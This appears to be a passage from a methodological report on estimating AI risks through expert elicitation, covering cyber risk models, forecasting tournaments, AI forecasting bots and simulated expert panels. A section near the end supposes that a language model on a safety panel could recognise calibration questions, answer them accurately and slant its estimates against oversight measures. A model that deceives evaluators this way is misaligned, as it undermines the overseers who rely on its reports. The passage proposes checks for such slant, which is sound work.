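Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the method on a single step, estimating a criminal group's chance of successfully developing and deploying malware against a large company. In a two-hour online workshop based on the IDEA protocol, they told cybersecurity experts that the chance was 25% without AI. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a standard set of tests for AI models. The easiest had taken the fastest human team seven minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. For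 each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from an LLM that could solve that puzzle but none harder. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

Eleven of the 20 people invited accepted, but only seven answered every question. The team also excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. If trained people can misread a question about one step during a workshop with time for discussion, a survey covering ten steps needs careful testing beforehand.

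The same research group then built nine complete models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a human panel for only one of them, a model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. The model had ten factors because the team had split the chance of success into several steps. Each expert judged every factor at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates in each round of the IDEA protocol. The whole process takes weeks or months.

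For the other eight models, the team had an LLM play five imaginary cybersecurity experts. The team could compare the LLM with the human panel on the ransomware model, where the LLM's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates, the human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase the damage could be more than ten times the LLM's.

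### Combining the steps

To combine the human panel's answers, the team fitted a probability distribution to each expert's range for each factor. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculated the annual damage. It repeated this many times, with every expert equally likely to be picked, so the experts were weighted equally.

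Taking all the values in a run from one expert keeps that expert's assumptions together. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance of success each, and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% chance. They therefore expect 1 and 50 successful attacks, an average of 25.5. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each value, half of its runs would combine one expert's number of attacks with the other's chance of success, a view neither holds, and the average would fall to 16.5.

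In the human panel's results, the average damage with AI exceeded the damage in three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very bad outcomes largely determined the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to estimate and that modeling them separately would be better. A funder should ask for the probability that damage exceeds some level as well as for the average.

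### How errors multiply

Small errors multiply along the chain, as disagreements did in the Carnegie workshops. An expert who is 20% too high on each of ten factors gets a total six times too high. If each estimate is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by a factor of about nine. If the errors all go in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 1,024. Experts who are generally too worried or too relaxed about AI are likely to make errors in the same direction.

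In two of the nine cyber models, those on espionage and on ransomware attacks against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The LLM estimated that AI tools would slightly hinder these attackers at several steps, and the small reductions multiplied. It also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which removed some of the worst outcomes and lowered the average. This second reason is unrelated to how useful AI is to attackers. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, but thinks the models can help show which risks deserve priority.

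An error in a factor that two interventions share doesn't change their ranking, as with the baseline risk in the nuclear survey. But an error in the estimated damage per cyberattack can change how an intervention that reduces cybercrime ranks against one that reduces biological risk, because only the cybercrime model includes that factor.

Analysts also have to decide how finely to split the steps. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that a narrow question is easier to answer and can show where a safeguard would help most. But a list of specific routes to a harm will leave some out, whereas an expert asked a broad question may allow for routes she can't name. Experts may imagine different routes for the same step. If one pictures a stolen password and another a software flaw, their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

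The team tested whether a reviewer would notice errors in a model's baseline figures. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. Other organisers could easily run the same check, though a test with one reviewer and three errors is very small.

### Adding an intervention to the model

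So far the cyber models estimate how AI increases the damage, but not how much a particular intervention would reduce it. They assume attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and leave out new defences. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker can get around the safeguards.

Suppose attacks would cause $100 million of damage a year without AI and $180 million if every attacker could use it freely. If 90% of attackers can get around the safeguards, the expected damage is 100 + 0.9 × 80 = $172 million. Safeguards that cut this share to 30% would reduce the expected damage to $124 million. That would block two-thirds of the attackers who now have access but remove only 28% of the damage, because most of the damage doesn't depend on AI. The calculation would overstate the benefit if attackers switched to another model or another kind of attack, as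 they might.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied a six-factor model to epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimated that their annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI passed certain thresholds and nobody added safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. These six- and sevenfold increases are close to the fivefold increase in the conditional forecasts, although the questions covered different events and different AI abilities. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the studies were independent, but Righetti co-wrote the biorisk study and drew on its survey for the model. The ranges around the estimates are also very wide, with Righetti's 1.0% having a range of 0.15% to 13%.

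An online calculator lets readers replace any of Righetti's numbers with their own. Someone who disagrees with the total can find the factor responsible, and a funder can see how much reducing that factor would help.

### Comparing projects directly

The quickest approach is to ask experts how many times more valuable one project is than another. Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* describes how six researchers compared nine of these grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy is a large charitable funder. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted. They had several years of hindsight when they estimated how much difference each grant had made, so their task was easier than that of a funder choosing between new proposals.

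The researchers first used an app to compare pairs of grants, estimating how much more valuable one was than the other. They then compared each grant with a similar reference grant, and compared the reference grants with a year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. For many grants, the 90% ranges that the same researcher gave by the two methods did not overlap, so disagreement between experts does not explain the mismatch. The comparison covers five people, because one other participant used only the app.

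After seeing both sets of answers, the researchers gave a new best guess. About a month later, after an hour's discussion, they divided roughly 100 points of value among the grants. Their answers now mostly agreed. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, all six ranges overlapped. But wide ranges overlap easily, and one researcher's ran from 0.1 to 1,000.

Sempere regards the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy, because people may have learned from one another or deferred to the group. The summaries also show the researchers' means before the discussion but their medians afterwards. Means are more sensitive to extreme values, so some of the apparent agreement could come from the switch to medians. One of the six researchers had only read notes of the discussion.

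In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere had found similar inconsistency when six researchers, most of them the same people, compared 15 pieces of research. One participant's answers for neighbouring items implied that one document was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. The researchers put the documents in a fairly similar order but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable the best ones were, with one researcher's values spanning about five orders of magnitude and another's nearly 13. Such answers are therefore more useful for ranking research than for deciding how to divide a budget.

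### An arithmetic error that anyone can find

Sempere's account of the grant experiment also estimates the value of GovAI, the research group behind the Oxford grant, in steps. It assumes a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that the AI company DeepMind is then the developer. GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. The reduction in existential risk is therefore

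12% × 30% × 90% × 5 percentage points = 0.162 percentage points.

Sempere reports 0.081 points, half the correct figure. Multiplying by the initial 50% as well would give this result, but that treats an improvement of five percentage points as an improvement of 5%. A second version uses ranges instead of single numbers, with a much lower typical value for GovAI's effect, and reports 0.52 points, but the ranges imply an average of about 0.05. As reported, the second estimate is about six times the first, but once both are corrected it is about a third of the first.

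Neither error is much evidence about whether GovAI was a good investment, since the inputs were quick guesses. But readers can find and correct the errors because each step is visible. Before the discussion, one of the six researchers assigned the Oxford grant 71% of the total value of all nine grants, a figure nobody could check in the same way.

### Which method suits which intervention?

| | Conditional forecast | Risk model | Direct comparison |
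|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Moderate: each intervention needs a precise scenario | High: weeks or months for a detailed model | Low: 20 to 40 hours in total for nine grants |
| Transparency | Shows the size of the effect, but the steps only if experts explain them | Shows every step | Shows the ranking, but usually not the reasons |
| Negative effects | Easy to state | Visible only if the model includes the harmful step | Awkward to express as ratios |
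| Basic research | Effects may be too small to estimate | Many uncertain links | Possible, but answers are inconsistent |

Research can make things worse, for example if an interpretability finding helps companies build more dangerous models. In a conditional forecast, an expert can show this by giving a higher risk with the research than without it. A model of how attackers break into a company leaves that effect out unless someone adds it. Negative values are also a problem for direct comparisons, because Sempere combined the app's answers using a geometric mean, which multiplies values and takes a root. If one answer is 8 and another is −2, their product is −16, which has no real square root. Dividing points between projects works better, provided the organisers allow negative points. One researcher's final range for the Oxford grant ran from −16 to 54.

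Basic research is difficult for all three methods. If a grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%, most experts would write 10% both times. It is easier to ask how much a specific discovery would reduce the risk, and separately how much the grant would raise the chance of making it. Suppose a reliable way to detect lying by AI models would remove 5% of a 10% risk, and a grant would raise the chance of finding one from 20% to 22%. The grant would then reduce the risk by

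10% × 5% × 2 percentage points = 0.01 percentage points,

or a fall from 10% to 9.99%.

The calculation has the same form as the one in the nuclear survey, except that it uses success in research instead of adoption by governments. It counts only the discovery named in the question, so it will undervalue research whose main benefits nobody has foreseen. Risk models have the same limitation. They also lack a starting point for loss of control over AI because, as Murray and colleagues note, that risk has no baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control too, but they have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks.

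Direct comparisons let an expert allow for benefits she can't spell out. The 15 research documents in Sempere's earlier exercise ranged from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. No one had to explain how either would prevent a disaster, which also makes the numbers hard to check.

Sempere favours direct comparisons for relatively minor decisions and step-by-step estimates for important ones. A funder with 40 small proposals could use comparisons to choose a shortlist, then spend the experts' remaining time on the few largest. Of the three proposals in the running example, evaluations and incident reporting suit a risk model best, because experts can say who would act on a test result or a report and which harm that would prevent. For interpretability, the funder could ask about two or three specific discoveries, then use direct comparisons to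 check whether experts think these account for most of its value.

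## How well do experts, superforecasters and language models predict AI outcomes?

Every method in the previous section depends on forecasts about AI, and researchers can now check some earlier forecasts against what happened. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but in one laboratory trial they overestimated how much it would help people. A panel of researchers did no better than chance at predicting which of two machine-learning ideas would work better.

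### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that lasted four months and gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether good short-term forecasters had distinctive views about long-term risk.

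The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

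Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
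| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we multiply the probabilities in each column as if the outcomes were independent, the experts' result is about 65 times as high as the superforecasters'. But one mistaken belief about the pace of AI progress would lower all four of a forecaster's figures. The table is therefore good evidence that superforecasters misjudged that pace, but much weaker evidence that experts are better at forecasting AI in general.

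Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts may have been more accurate about AI because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI did progress rapidly.

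Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile. The median still did not beat the trend rule, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak.

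An organiser who has a data series should show experts the trend and ask them to justify any forecast that departs from it. This works for the number of reported incidents or the score on a dangerous-capability test, but no such series exists for the effect of an interpretability programme on the chance of catastrophe.

### Short-run accuracy and views on existential risk

In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions was not clearly related to how likely they thought the long-term catastrophes were. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

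Suppose a funder applied performance weighting to the participants' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, using their scores on the 38 questions. The weighted estimate would probably be close to the unweighted one, because accurate forecasters held much the same range of views as inaccurate ones. Testing the participants would not have settled whether to believe the worried or the sceptical ones.

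Part of the explanation may be that the scores are noisy. Luck in the scores shrinks the correlation that researchers can observe:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill).

If half the variation were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level, so the tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship, though it is less likely to have missed a strong one.

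The out-of-sample tests of the Classical Model don't contradict this result, because they only checked whether skill on some calibration questions carries over to others in the same study, not whether it carries over to forecasts for 2100. A funder can reasonably weight experts by their performance on near-term steps in a risk model, such as how often testers will get past a safeguard, without giving them extra say about the chance of extinction.

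Other questions in the tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

In a later study, forecasters predicted how access to AI would affect people's performance, rather than how AI models would score on benchmarks. Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and several large language models from mid-2025. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three main tasks.

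| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Superforecasters came closest to both results, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, but the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of the institute's random resamples.

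The last column is the most relevant to a funder, because the value of an intervention depends on the difference it makes. The superforecasters were barely better than the virologists in that column. Their advantage came mostly from realising how few novices would succeed, with or without AI. The virologists may have overestimated the novices because virologists find the tasks routine.

The trial was also small. Its percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. By a rough calculation, the true effect of the language models could be anywhere from a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise. That makes the 15-point rise implied by the overall medians unlikely, but a modest benefit is still possible.

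The forecasters in this study erred in the opposite direction from those in the tournament. One language model had already matched top virologists on a written test, yet the models available that summer gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory. Assuming that everything will happen sooner is therefore not enough to correct forecasts about AI. Experts have to judge separately how fast test scores will rise and how much a given score matters in practice. The trial's result may also soon be out of date. Forecasters expected a repeat with newer models to find a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

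Of the 65 forecasters who then answered again, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although the institute's summary says that most lowered them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started with a median of 0.18%, which was not far below the rest, given that the middle half of all the forecasters' answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. As in the tournament, people who were more accurate on a question with a known answer did not have very different views of the larger risk.

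### Can experts tell which interventions will work?

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to forecast how much effort online workers would put into a dull task under 15 different incentives. Their average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank and citations did not predict accuracy. The academics forecast the amount of effort more accurately than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effort.

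Predicted rankings were less accurate in a study of gym attendance, *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, by Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021). Scientists designed 54 digital programmes to encourage exercise and tested them on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Just under half significantly increased visits, but impartial judges failed to predict which would work best. The programmes were all similar, so many of the differences in their effects were small. Experts may do better when the options differ greatly, as some of the incentives in the earlier study did.

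In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing machine-learning ideas from published papers and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. One pair might be two methods for getting past a model's safety training. The team recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, including alignment. Most of the researchers had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each judgment.

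The majority vote of the five researchers was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs. Choosing the best person on each topic afterwards, based on their score on the same questions, raised this to only 60%. The researchers also hardly agreed with one another. Each person's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

A version of the language model GPT-4.1 that the team trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and equipped to look up papers got 29 pairs right (64.4%), only seven more than the researchers' 22. It scored 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, which is much firmer evidence that the outcomes are partly predictable. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%. The team asked the models each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random guessing would therefore score 25%,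 so the untrained model probably had some ability to predict outcomes too.

The model got 63.6% right on 33 pairs built from unpublished research, which it could not have seen. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models with similar training can match or beat the leading general-purpose ones, again on language-processing research with success measured by benchmark scores.

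Choosing between two published methods is harder than many decisions a funder faces, because both ideas were good enough for someone to try. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed ideas from proposal to result. They randomly assigned 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. Human researchers had proposed 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had proposed the other 24. Expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then rated the finished projects on nearly the same scales that earlier reviewers had used for the proposals.

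| Mean overall score out of 10 | As a proposal | As a finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI system's ideas scored significantly better as proposals, but that advantage disappeared once people had tried them. On most measures, the ideas' scores before and after were only weakly correlated. Reviewers' ratings are an imperfect measure of success, and the study covered only one kind of quick, cheap research. Still, the reviewers' comments suggest that the proposal scores were misleading because reviewers often judged how good an idea would be if it worked. The importance question in the survey of 105 research areas also assumed success.

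These results are a reason for funders to pay for small trials as well as opinions. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, so pay for an average project came to about $2,700, not counting computing. That is much less than a large grant, although a prompting method is far easier to test than a new field of research.

### Language models as forecasters

If human panels are slow and often wrong, organisers might prefer to ask a language model. On short-term questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots, which are programs that research a question and submit a forecast without human help. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

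For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, Metaculus calculates the score as

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability).

In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team averaged −20, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the shortfall was under 1%, but four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

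The contest also shows the benefit of selecting forecasters by performance. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten. The spring contest's top ten also did well. Metaculus had chosen them by their results on separate questions that the professionals didn't answer, so the comparison was out of sample. The bots had answered up to 198 of these separate questions, many more than any expert panel could answer in a workshop.

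The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone, and updated them little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Metaculus avoids the problem because its professionals answer the same new questions as the bots and can discuss them.

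Good Judgment also complains that ForecastBench shows models the prediction-market prices for some questions, and this complaint matters more for AI safety. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A model can forecast well by copying the market price, but no market prices the effect of an incident reporting law on the chance of catastrophe, so copying would not help the funder. The contests' questions also resolve within months, so models, like superforecasters, have a gap in their record on longer-range questions.

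### Language models on an expert panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models on questions closer to those in a risk model. They gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and ran them through a Delphi study, with another copy writing the anonymous summaries. A three-round study with people usually takes three or four months.

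The true answers to the target questions were unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for signs that the estimates were unreliable. In the main test, they hid an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking problems and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. The two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 percentage points on average, whereas guessing the other agents' average success rate would have been off by 12 to 20. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the test, the estimates became useless, which suggests that the models had used the names and not just the pattern of the numbers.

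This check is sensible but easy, because estimating a missing score from about 20 similar ones is much simpler than estimating how much a safeguard reduces crime. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the agent with the hidden score was better than every agent on the list, and questions about future AI usually concern systems better than any existing one. The models' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

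Lorenz and Fritz then used language models to repeat three human-panel studies, including the one on malware development described earlier. Average estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.1, 13 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 17 for a second human panel. In the ice-sheet study, the models' median for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. Model and human estimates were generally closest near known baselines and furthest apart for distant years and much more capable AI. Agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy, because models learn from what those experts write and may repeat their mistakes.

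Simulated panels are already useful for testing questions. In the ransomware study, the briefing stated that 30% of victims paid and that those victims paid $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the explanations, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median. An organiser could run this kind of test in an afternoon, before taking up any expert's time.

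### Shared errors

Four of five simulated experts made that mistake with GPT-5.1, and four of five made it with Claude Opus 4.1. Giving copies of a model different job titles does not make them independent. If every pair of panellists has errors with a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* of them is worth as much as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five panellists are worth about 2.3 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, five are worth 1.1, and so are a hundred.

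The correlation between copies of a model is hard to measure for questions without known answers, but Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that it is high. In the first round of the ransomware study, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same simulated expert running on two different models differed by 4.8. After the copies saw a summary of one another's answers, the average difference within a model fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Someone who looked only at one model's final answers would therefore have missed most of the disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round answers and differences between models as signs of uncertainty.

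In the original ransomware study, Murray and colleagues also found that simulated experts were less uncertain than human experts, especially about more capable AI. The simulated experts' estimates of total risk fell further below the human panel's as AI became more capable. But in Lorenz and Fritz's repeat of the study, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to give higher estimates than people did for the most capable AI. The choice of model can therefore affect whether a simulated panel's estimates are higher or lower than a human panel's.

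Using many separately built systems doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers after the spring contest. The ten highest-placed respondents all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. This may be one reason why adding bots to a team stopped helping at about ten.

An analyst who puts language models on a weighted panel should count all copies of a model as one panellist. Otherwise, five copies would together get five times the weight of a human expert who did equally well on the calibration questions. The answers to those questions must also have become known only after the model's training data ends, since the model may otherwise have read them.

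### Judging their own oversight

Language models on an AI safety panel would have a conflict of interest because they would be rating measures aimed at models like themselves, such as monitoring or limits on release. An interpretability researcher who rates interpretability has a similar conflict. Training might also have led a model to favour its developer's preferred safety methods, or given it goals that oversight would obstruct. The studies of simulated panels can't show whether this distorts estimates, because they covered cyberattacks and ice sheets, not restrictions on AI.

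Calibration questions would reveal a slant only if it affected answers that the organisers can check. A model that identified the test questions could answer them accurately and still give slanted answers about the long-run value of oversight. A human expert could do the same, but she would be only one member of the panel, whereas a single slanted model might supply all of the panel's answers.

A simulated panel is easy to rerun, so organisers can check it for slant by changing who the question is about. They might ask how much a monitoring system would reduce sabotage by agents built on the panel's own model, then ask the same question, with identical evidence, about a rival company's agents. The estimate should stay the same if only the name has changed. Organisers could also compare models from several developers with a human panel and look for disagreements that appear on questions about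 oversight but not on other questions of similar difficulty. The funder could use such disagreements to decide which estimates to take to human experts, though the disagreements alone would not establish who was right.

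## How can judgments be checked when the outcome may never be observed?

The funder's question can't be settled by waiting to see what happens, as most forecasts can. Suppose she pays for an incident reporting system and no AI catastrophe has happened by 2100. The system may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. If a catastrophe does happen, the system may still have made it less likely. Either way, nobody can use the outcome to score an expert who said the system would remove 10% of the risk.

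Scores on questions with known answers offer limited help, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. One reason to expect this, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that a forecaster's record is informative only if the new event arises in much the same way as the events she has forecast before, and an AI catastrophe has no close precedent.

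When an outcome may never be observed, researchers can still check whether experts report their real opinions, whether each expert's probabilities are consistent with each other, and how well experts understand what others think. A panel can pass all of these checks and still be wrong if its members share a mistake.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and judge well, her best guess at that median should also be her best guess at the truth.

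The two can come apart. Suppose an expert thinks that a monitoring system would remove 20% of the risk of sabotage by AI, and the other team's median is 8%. If the penalty is the squared difference, an answer of 20% costs her 144 points and an answer of 8% costs nothing. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Her best answer is

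(*a* × her own estimate + *b* × her guess at the others' answer) ÷ (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is how much she cares about being right and *b* is the size of the prize. If *a* and *b* are equal and she guesses the other team's answer correctly, she says 14%. The model avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, so that her own estimate is also her best guess at everyone else's. That assumption rules out a shared error from the start.

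Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York. One group competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to the actual outcomes. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that the winners would be drawn at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a measure that used participants' full ranges instead of their medians, the first group did slightly better than the second.

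The experiment shows that the incentive makes people try harder, but the conditions were favourable because the superforecasters on the panel were competing to be closest to the actual outcomes. On a question about preventing catastrophe, neither team would be competing to be closest to the actual outcome.

A second study came closer to the funder's problem. In August 2020, 22 forecasters with strong records, in two teams, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The forecasters expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders,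 which the forecasters had rated the best single policy, although the orders researchers studied were often less strict.

The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and their predictions were much too low. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but the reported number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams' close agreement on the policies did not reveal this error, since forecasters who read the same epidemiological models can agree because they have made the same mistake.

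Most participants seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an average they estimated at 15%.

The method has other weaknesses that matter for AI safety:

- If everyone expects everyone else to give a lazy answer, giving the same lazy answer wins the prize. Karger and colleagues rely on recruiting some forecasters whom the others know to be conscientious.
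- Forecasters have a reason to ignore private information. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unpublished interpretability result would lose money by using it if the other team didn't know about it. Large teams help with obscure public information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a large team is no more likely to find a company secret.
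- Friends on opposite teams can agree on their answers in advance, which is hard to prevent in a field where many people know one another.

When experts are paid to match a panel's view, the choice of panel can also change the answer they give. In the 2024 nuclear survey, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe at 5% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. If the organisers had paid an expert who believed 5% to match the superforecasters, she would have had a reason to say 1%, provided she guessed their view correctly. Paying her to match other experts would have rewarded her for saying 5%, and neither answer would be evidence about the true risk.

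Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

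This result may give a funder less reason to trust the lower estimates than it seems to, because skill at predicting others may partly measure how ordinary a person's own opinions are. People often assume that others think as they do. Someone who does this will predict the median well if her view is typical, even without any special insight, and badly if her view is unusual, even if it is right.

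Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose using people's predictions of one another's judgments to assess both long-range forecasts and measures for reducing risk. Under this approach, the funder would pay experts to predict how another panel would rate her three proposals. This would encourage careful answers, but the experts could still all overrate the same proposal.

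### The Bayesian truth serum and the "surprisingly popular" rule

Reciprocal scoring gives an expert with a correct but unpopular view a reason to hide it. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, aims to reward her for stating it. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. If she chooses answer *k*, her score is

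ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ) + Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ),

where *x* is the actual share choosing an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, *p* is her own prediction, and the sum covers all the answers. The first part is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero if she predicts the shares perfectly and negative otherwise.

Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People predict that 75% will say yes and 25% will say no, but the actual shares are 60% and 40%. The first part of the score is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for people who said no and ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for people who said yes. Anyone who predicted 75% and 25% loses 0.05 for inaccuracy. The totals are therefore 0.42 for no and −0.28 for yes, even though yes was the majority answer.

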